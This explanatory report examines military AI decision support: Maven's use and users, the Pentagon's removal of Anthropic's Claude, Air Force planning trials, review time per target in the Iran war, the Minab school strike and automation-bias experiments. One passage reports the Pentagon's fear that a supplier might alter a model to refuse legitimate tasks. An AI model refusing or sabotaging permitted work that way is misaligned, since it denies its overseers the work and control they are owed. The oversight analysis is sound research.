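General chatbots get less attention than Maven because they are not used to aim missiles, but they may matter more in decisions on going to war because they draft and summarise text. The false report about the Chinese ship began with an analyst's question to a chatbot, and an official who insists on AI-processed papers will pass some of them to superiors.

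### Outside the United States

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), by M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, in Military Strategy Magazine, reports that the alliance announced in August 2026 that the system was fully operational after tests across its military command. About 550 military staff had used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. Member governments decide on NATO operations in the North Atlantic Council, and the announcement does not show that their ambassadors use the system.

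Even so, the purchase could make states, not just offices, depend on the same systems. If a European minister doubted an American warning and asked NATO's headquarters for a second opinion, that opinion might come through the same platform and American satellites. The risk depends on how much data the two versions of Maven share, which outsiders cannot see.

According to Chatham House, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and puts the targets it identifies on a map. The evidence on Israel comes largely from press investigations and official replies to them. The New York Times reported that the army used AI to help identify possible targets in Gaza, while the army described its systems as "merely tools for analysts". Both accounts can be true, but whether "merely" is accurate depends on how much of the systems'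 output the analysts changed or rejected.

Use in Britain and China is much harder to describe. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists both, along with Russia and Ukraine, among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting, but gives no user numbers or details of their systems. MizarVision, a Chinese company, advertises its tracking of American forces, but this is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders use. The public knows more about American use partly because American officials announce user numbers at conferences and American courts publish facts about military contracts that other governments would keep secret.

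### The political tier

Intelligence analysis is the best-documented link between these tools and political leaders. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists as undisputed that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The company's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence with it. This confirms the indirect use that Assaad and Williams described, but it does not show which assessments the model was used for or whether any of them reached a president.

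The same court order mentions an August 2025 agreement to offer a government version of Claude to the civilian executive branch, the legislature and the judiciary. Congressional staff could in principle have checked the administration's case for a war with the same model that intelligence analysts had used to prepare it. The agreement alone doesn't show that anyone in these branches used Claude.

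The raid that captured Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026 comes closest to a documented case of AI supporting a political decision to use force, since only the US political leadership could order such an attack on another state. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that the US military used Anthropic's tools to plan the raid, and that the company found out only afterwards. Planning a raid is different from deciding to launch one, but a president is more likely to approve an operation if the plan looks feasible. Nothing public indicates that the US president or his close advisers saw the model's output, or that the plan would have looked worse without it.

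Prediction tools have been used in this role for longer than language models. Erskine and Miller cite a system that contractors built with American special forces, meant to predict Taliban attacks. It is an example of machine warning, but the attacks were part of a war that had already lasted for years. A wrong forecast might have sent a patrol to the wrong district, and a commander would soon have known. Forecasts that a neighbouring state will invade can't be checked as regularly. The other firm they name is Rhombus Power. One of the sources cited for it is an article by the retired general Stanley McChrystal and Anshu Roy, the firm's founder, so that article should count as a supplier's account.

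Suppliers are marketing AI tools to senior customers. When Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, it promised to help officials "in their decision-making processes". Scale AI advertised a military version of Meta's Llama model to "strategic planners, and decision-makers", for work such as understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. Erskine and Miller point out that a government considering war would want these functions, and they call more direct use "imminent and inevitable". Their prediction is plausible, given how fast the tools have spread at lower levels, but the sales announcements add little evidence for it.

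None of this evidence concerns the staff around a head of government or the diplomats in a foreign ministry. Such offices are small and secretive, and they can buy a chatbot subscription without signing a noticeable contract. The lack of evidence could therefore mean that they make little use of AI or that they do not talk about it.

### One supplier's model inside the system

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 revealed how much of this apparatus relied on a single model. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude provided Maven's language functions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". Because several commands used the same model, a systematic error in Claude could have reached analysts at all of them at once.

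In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Hegseth allowed six months for the handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

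Removing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months, mostly during a war or its aftermath. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Eleven days later Stanley said that it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

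In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. A win for the company would not by itself return Claude to Pentagon use, since the California judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

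The litigation also showed how little either side could check. Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses its model, and it could not enforce its restrictions by technical means. The Pentagon feared that the company might alter the model to refuse legitimate tasks. The appeals court found this fear reasonable, but the California judge saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a model's advice contributed to a disastrous decision, the supplier could not tell an inquiry what officials had asked.

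Michael's remedy is to keep several models available. He says Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster than either, but he didn't compare the models' errors, and popularity and speed are poor guides to accuracy. An analyst who had spent a year learning where Claude went wrong had to start again with its successors. Michael also said the leading model changes every month or even every week, so a department that always wants the best one will repeatedly make its staff learn a new model's errors.

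Having several models makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them and helps protect it if it loses a supplier, but does less to reduce its dependence on the platform and data they share. The models in Maven all use Palantir's platform, which RUSI describes as running on Amazon's cloud, and they read the same data feeds. The Pentagon has also become more dependent on that platform by replacing half a dozen or more older systems with Maven.

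### What the number of users leaves out

Maven's 100,000 users are about one in thirty of the Pentagon's roughly three million people, counting reservists and civilian staff. That share could overstate or understate Maven's influence, because a supply clerk who checks fuel deliveries and a planner who drafts options for a strike on another state each count as one user, while a president who reads those options in a printed memo is not counted.

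Usage totals also don't show how people use AI, and better figures on daily log-ins would not show it either. Some people consult a system before they make up their minds, while others look for support afterwards. The subordinates who must run each paper through AI before entering their superior's office will use it every time, but some will surely ignore the result.

To measure AI's influence, an organisation would have to record an assessment before and after its author saw the AI's output, then trace any changes up the chain of command. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that, in the rush, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

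## Trials and wartime use: what happens to human review when targeting speeds up

Trials and wars are better evidence than user numbers of how faster software affects human review. Experimenters have timed how quickly people and programs produce plans, and governments have counted the targets their forces hit, but hardly anyone has published how long a person looked at each target. Estimates of review time therefore rely on arithmetic, accounts from unnamed officers and what investigators find after something goes wrong.

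### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, shaped much of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. They began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Soldiers practise finding possible targets, discarding those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that can fire. The soldiers start with simple simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

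*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports the best-known result, that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The brief is about how the Army got the system built, and it does not define "performance" or provide test data for the comparison.

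The two numbers may not cover the same roles. The 2003 figure seems to include support staff, while the small cell depended on engineers from at least 21 companies who were presumably not counted among the 20. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also overstates the result. It cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time that accurate targeting takes, but a hundredfold cut in staff for the same output does not imply any cut in time.

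The effect on oversight depends on what the other 1,980 people did. The Army lost little if they copied coordinates from one screen to another, but if some of them knew the area and objected to bad targets, it lost a check that would not show up in any measure of output. Probasco describes the older process as manual, inefficient and prone to error, so probably much of the labour saved was clerical.

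The exercises also helped soldiers find faults. Some noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because the engineers were at hand and the corps repeated its cycle of development and testing every 90 days, conditions that are rare in a war.

If 20 people shared the work, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, would leave each person 72 seconds per decision. General Erik Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the project's progress by targeting efficiency. By that standard, a cell that spent longer on its checks would look worse unless someone also counted the mistakes it avoided.

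### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, companies supplied software to help with part of battle planning, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of military staff.

| Experiment | People | Software | Reported quality of the software's output |
|---|---|---|---|
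| DASH 1, summer 2025 | – | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, though some plans would not work |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under one minute | 97% of plans valid for the best tool |

In DASH 2, the software produced each plan about 400 times faster than the staff did. Breaking Defense calculated this in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) from figures Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. Claude added that not all the plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

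In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. At one minute per solution, a reviewer would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. The department also describes a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Even at 90%, 600 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid, compared with 1,800 at 70%. In practice, staff would review only the few solutions that the software ranked highest.

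DASH 3 produced the figures that advocates quote most. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article by Henley, describes how six companies and one in-house team brought tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British personnel tested them on problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said that the software was "up to 90%" faster and that the best tool's plans were 97% valid. He also said that the software took under one minute. The staff took 19 minutes, so this would be a saving of about 95%, and the two speeds may describe different tools or tasks.

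Henley does not say who decided whether a plan was valid, or by what criteria. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The Air Force is also developing the tools and organised the contest. This does not prove bias, but an outsider would want to know whether the judges could tell a machine's plan from a person's, and how many plans they scored.

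The comparison also sets the best of several tools against what seems to be the typical human result. Henley gives no average for the tools and no figure for the best human team. People had other handicaps as well, which Ohlund readily explained to Breaking Defense:

- The organisers deliberately took the staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare.
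- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure, and the best software did not.
- The company behind the 97% result had prepared the material for its tool beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance.
- The systems and data were unclassified approximations of those the staff normally use.

Weather was also mostly missing. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 was a plan that ignored the weather, so the 97% may not reflect one of the software's known weaknesses.

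Even if the result is entirely right, DASH 3 tested only one of the 13 steps that Ohlund's team counts in making an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, which they surely do not, cutting the time for one by 90% would shorten the whole process by about 7%. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The published results don't include how long people took to check a plan. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, called some outputs "80% solutions" and said that working with them increased her trust. Such a plan is a useful draft if its reader can find the errors, but staff who did not write it have to reconstruct its assumptions. Fewer than half of people's own plans were valid in this unfamiliar scenario, so it is doubtful that they would have caught most of the software's mistakes, although spotting a flaw can be easier than writing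 a good plan.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used this kind of speed in its campaign against Iran. CSIS calls the 1,000 or more targets of the first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, which agrees fairly well with the White House count.

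Admiral Brad Cooper, the U.S. commander in the region, said on 11 March that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Cooper also insisted humans had approved the strike on the school in Minab, though it may have condensed a more general remark. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worries that their approval could become a formality, and witnesses before Congress voiced a similar concern in September, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

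Whether approval is a formality depends partly on how long it takes. One officer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds per target. Twenty officers dividing the same targets under the same conditions would have about 29 minutes per target.

| Pace | Targets | One approver | Twenty reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army goal from Scarlet Dragon | 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
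| First day in Iran | 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Later pace, upper figure | 500 a day | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Average over 38 days | 342 a day | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Later pace, lower figure | 300 a day | 4.8 minutes | 96 minutes |

The right-hand column assumes that 20 people are working at every hour, which takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts, and that one person handles each target from start to finish. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to review every target, each of them would have less than ten minutes per target on the first day. If one senior officer had to review every target at the end, that officer would again have 86 seconds for each, however many people had already worked on the file.

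The public does not know how many reviewers there were, and even that number would not show how much review each target received, because armed forces prepare many targets in advance. Since an air base does not move, analysts can compile a file on it in peacetime, lawyers can examine it at leisure, and a commander can approve hundreds of such targets before the first aircraft takes off. A state that chooses the date of its attack can review the whole opening list beforehand. A mobile missile launcher that appears at noon and may leave at one o'clock gets much less attention, but it and the air base each count as one target struck.

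The totals are misleading in other ways. They leave out the targets that officers considered and rejected, which also took time. They count a radar mast the same as Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the first day's strikes. The slower pace of later weeks may not reflect more careful review, since new targets had to be found once the prepared ones ran out. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that the list "had been mostly exhausted," according to sources O'Connor cites second-hand.

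Preparing targets early gives reviewers time, but their approval becomes less reliable as the information behind it gets older. Before the strike, someone has to check again that the site is still what it was when they approved it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to about 175 deaths, and Iran has said that 168 children died. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict.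 The mission's findings on Minab concern the crime of deliberately attacking a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website, but American targeting records still listed the building as military, so the entry had probably been wrong for about a decade.

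Within two weeks, on 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault and that outdated data might be the reason. Two sources confirmed the American role to the Washington Post, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. Later reports suggest that insiders had noticed the problem. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note and the relevant systems did not exchange data. CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to a Greek summary by Σγούρδου (2026) for HuffPost.

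AI's part in this is much less certain. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In October, however, Bloomberg published an investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, based on people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had taken in the old label and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

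The two accounts are compatible. A person had failed to correct the entry long before, and the software then passed the error on quickly, with a recommendation attached. Staff drawing up the list by hand from the same database might well have included the school too. Lawfare cites earlier American strikes that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians there in 2021, before the Pentagon added commercial language models to its targeting software. But according to Bloomberg's sources, work that used to take hours now took minutes. In those hours, somebody might have opened a recent photograph or searched for the school's name.

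Twenty-nine minutes is plenty of time to find a school's website, but time alone would not have been enough, because the label "military" gives a reviewer no reason to look. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in past cases such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it only copies what staff already do.

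Central Command seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that it has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. That could help a great deal if the software compares old files with new images and public sources, but a second program that reads only the same database would repeat the old label.

The Pentagon has been slow to settle any of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's July report that a review of the intelligence had been delayed. In October, Bloomberg's sources expected senior officials to hold back the main findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and late that month the Pentagon still had not published them. The official record may be thin in any case. A US military spokesperson told Airwars, for *The first civilian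 confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. If that is true of most strikes, investigators cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, which would be the best way to tell whether the software makes errors more or less common.

### Did Lavender's reviewers take 20 seconds?

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a suspected militant before authorising a strike. At that rate, one reviewer could get through 180 people in an hour.

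Kahn and colleagues think the report of reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules for opening fire. They discuss the dispute only in a footnote, which gives no other figure for review time. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes the original reporting as politically contested and uses it only as an illustration.

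The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a 20-second final approval can come at the end of a check that took hours, and practice could have differed between units or between the early weeks of the war and later ones. Nobody has published the system's logs, which would show when each file was opened and approved. Until someone does, the 20-second figure should count as testimony about what some officers did, not as an average for the army.

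The two explanations call for different remedies. If reviewers had too little time, commanders could add reviewers or slow down. Suppose instead that commanders accepted anyone the system rated at least 90% likely to be a militant. Up to one in ten of the people near that threshold would be misidentified even if the ratings were perfectly accurate. A reviewer who saw only the data behind the ratings couldn't tell which people these were, even with more time. Reducing errors would then require new information or a stricter threshold, and the threshold is the commander's decision.

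### What reaches the reviewer

More review time also helps only with the options a reviewer is shown. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the more serious danger comes earlier, when software selects which options a commander sees. A commander affected by automation bias can still see the alternatives. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the alternatives never appear, and the commander can only approve or reject the option on the screen, unaware that others are missing.

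In a training exercise Talbert describes, an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a man who left by a side door in a simple disguise, because it ranked that camera's pictures below others that matched better. An analyst rewound the footage only after a sensor outside the system indicated that the man had gone, and then recognised him by his uneven walk. The system had worked as its designers intended. This is one anecdote, but it fits what happened in Minab, where the useful information was also outside the list.

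Software can also present people with decisions they would not otherwise face. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two farm labourers on their way home and maimed a third, according to the survivor. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

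Here the image recognition correctly identified a vehicle but could not show who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. That is a fair challenge to the system's promoters, but a rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction does not show that Maven caused them, because the intensity of the fighting and the rules for strikes can change at the same time. Without Maven, the commander might also have missed a car full of armed men.

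### What carries over to a decision for war

The figures for minutes per target do not apply to a cabinet, which has far fewer decisions to make and can usually postpone them. The 97% from DASH has no equivalent either. Experienced officers can judge whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach its target, but no panel can judge in advance whether a decision to go to war is valid. Targeting staff can see within hours whether a bomb hit the right building, although in Minab even that did not lead to a public explanation. A government may wait years to learn whether it was right to start a war.

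Errors in the data carry over much more readily from targeting to political decisions. A database entry that was wrong for a decade, and an analyst's correction that stayed in a separate system, could distort an assessment of a neighbour's intentions as easily as a target list. The way software selects options could have the same effect in both settings. If it gives the military staff three ways of using force but doesn't include waiting, the ministers who choose among them may never learn that another program or planner would have offered a fourth option. Talbert expects a related problem at the strategic level, where a recommendation could lead to a strike that the commander would not otherwise have ordered, and so to escalation.

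Success in targeting can also mislead leaders about their chances of winning a war. Before a war, a president may ask whether the armed forces can destroy the adversary's defences, and the software lets commanders answer truthfully that they can hit 1,000 targets in a day. Steven Feldstein, a former official, thinks that leaders have treated this capacity as a forecast of victory, which it is not. O'Connor reported that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. It isn't public whether the president's advisers made this mistake before the war, or whether anyone showed them an estimate that Maven had helped to produce.

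The two settings are most alike when there is warning of an incoming attack. A leader then has minutes to decide about a single item, much like an officer with a target on the screen, and has to rely on sensors that nobody in the room can check. Wartime reports cannot show whether a leader would defer to the machine, as some of Central Command's staff reportedly did, because nobody saw the same people make the same decision without the software.

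## Experiments and surveys: how people respond to machine advice

Experiments allow comparisons that wartime reports lack, because researchers can give similar people the same problem with different advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Researchers have done this with ordinary adults, cadets and serving soldiers, and have also surveyed senior officers. People did not consistently defer to machines. In one experiment most participants deferred to a robot that gave random advice, while in another, soldiers were less willing to act on information from a program than from a human officer. Nearly all the tasks involve a single target or weapon, so they resemble decisions made during a war more than the decision to start one.

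### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

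Participants then completed ten timed rounds. In each, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy, and then usually received advice from a supposed team member. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

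Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they switched when the advice disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it must have contradicted their first answer in about half of those rounds. If they hardly ever changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they switched in roughly 46% of the disagreements.

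But participants had good reason to doubt their own answers, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would give 2.5. Their high rate of switching is weak evidence of automation bias, because people who are guessing lose nothing by accepting someone else's guess. They also switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human, and favoured the AI only when both advisers were still in testing.

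Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how people's knowledge of AI affected their reliance on it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and found that reliance rose and then fell as scores increased. The estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Few participants were at the top of the index, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. If soldiers follow the same pattern, an eight-hour course on Maven could leave operators near the point where people rely on software most, though nobody has tested this.

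### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

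The researchers counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

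The first two percentages are lower than the last two because they have a different denominator. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so the 236 cadets had about 524 trials with AI advice. The 516 in the table must therefore include nearly all of these trials, even those in which the AI was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts statistically for differences between the groups, so it better measures how easily bad advice misleads people. The cadets still did much better than the public on this measure, and the margins of error do not overlap.

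The 45% figure for rejecting right advice needs more caution. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' trials, that is about 258 trials, and the cadets "rejected" its advice in 229 of them, or 89%. That rate is hard to believe if every rejection was a refusal to correct a wrong answer. The counts make more sense if they include every trial in which the AI was right and the cadet did not switch, even when the cadet's first answer was already right. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. At that rate, about 199 of the 258 first answers would have been right, and cadets would have refused a correction in only about 30 of the other 59 trials. This rough estimate suggests that most of the apparent aversion was agreement. Kahn and colleagues accept that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the software. Their finding that both groups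 rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice therefore doesn't show which error is the greater danger.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI probably helped the cadets resist wrong advice better than the matched public, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and it is harder to mislead someone who knows the answer. The matched public got only 52% of the practice pictures right. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against skill as the explanation. However, the model also adjusts for background in AI, and neither practice scores nor AI background predicted mistakes by itself, so it is doubtful that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

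Other differences between the cadets and the public remain. The cadets all attended an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots and their mistakes became familiar in the meantime. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on the year and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those three years. Testing civilian American students in 2025 would have largely separated the effect of the academy from that of the date.

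The cadets were warier of AI at the outset. They disagreed, by a margin of about 7 percentage points, that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public agreed by a margin of about 27. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if such descriptions were reliable. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, and in an army the description may come from the company that sells the system.

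The experiment could not test the other half of automation bias, in which people miss a threat because the system did not flag it. When no advice came, participants read that their team could not reach them, and the round ended. To test for missed threats, participants would have to watch for threats themselves, alongside a system that sometimes fails to flag one, and be able to act on their own. This is a serious gap, because the triage trap that Talbert describes consists of things the software never showed. A government that relies on warning software runs the same risk whenever the software shows no warning.

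### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, published online July 2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, comes closer to real practice. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's announcement of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, said personnel might either defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for a mistake.

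*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an Israeli study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This is surprising because Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds, but Shereshevsky warns that the result comes from a single study with clear limits.

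According to Shereshevsky, the gap between participants' responses to human and machine recommendations disappeared when they received more detail. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes a slightly weaker claim, that explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's comment under that post cites the paper's tables as showing that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, reviewers' own attitudes may affect their decisions whether a person or a machine supplied the target.

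Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives approval rates, and without them the result means little for oversight. If, hypothetically, personnel approved 95% of the strikes that humans proposed and 88% of those that software proposed, they would be showing aversion to AI but still coming close to rubber-stamping both. Rates of 60% and 30% would suggest that they examined the proposals seriously.

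An explanation that makes people more willing to approve a recommendation is useful only if the target is correct, and harmful otherwise. For the school in Minab, an accurate explanation would have cited the database entry that labelled the building as military, which might have reassured a reviewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which suggests that the best designs make users check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

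### What war college officers say they trust

Senior officers advise political leaders, so their attitudes are more relevant to the resort to force than those of cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for the highest ranks. An earlier article about the survey, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), describes a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) with nearly 100 usable responses.

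Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military technology that used AI, and rated each on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. In this conjoint experiment, nine attributes varied randomly and independently across the descriptions, so Lushenko could estimate how much each attribute changed the average rating. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.25 equals one step on the original scale.

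| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Most instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | About +0.10 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with people | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
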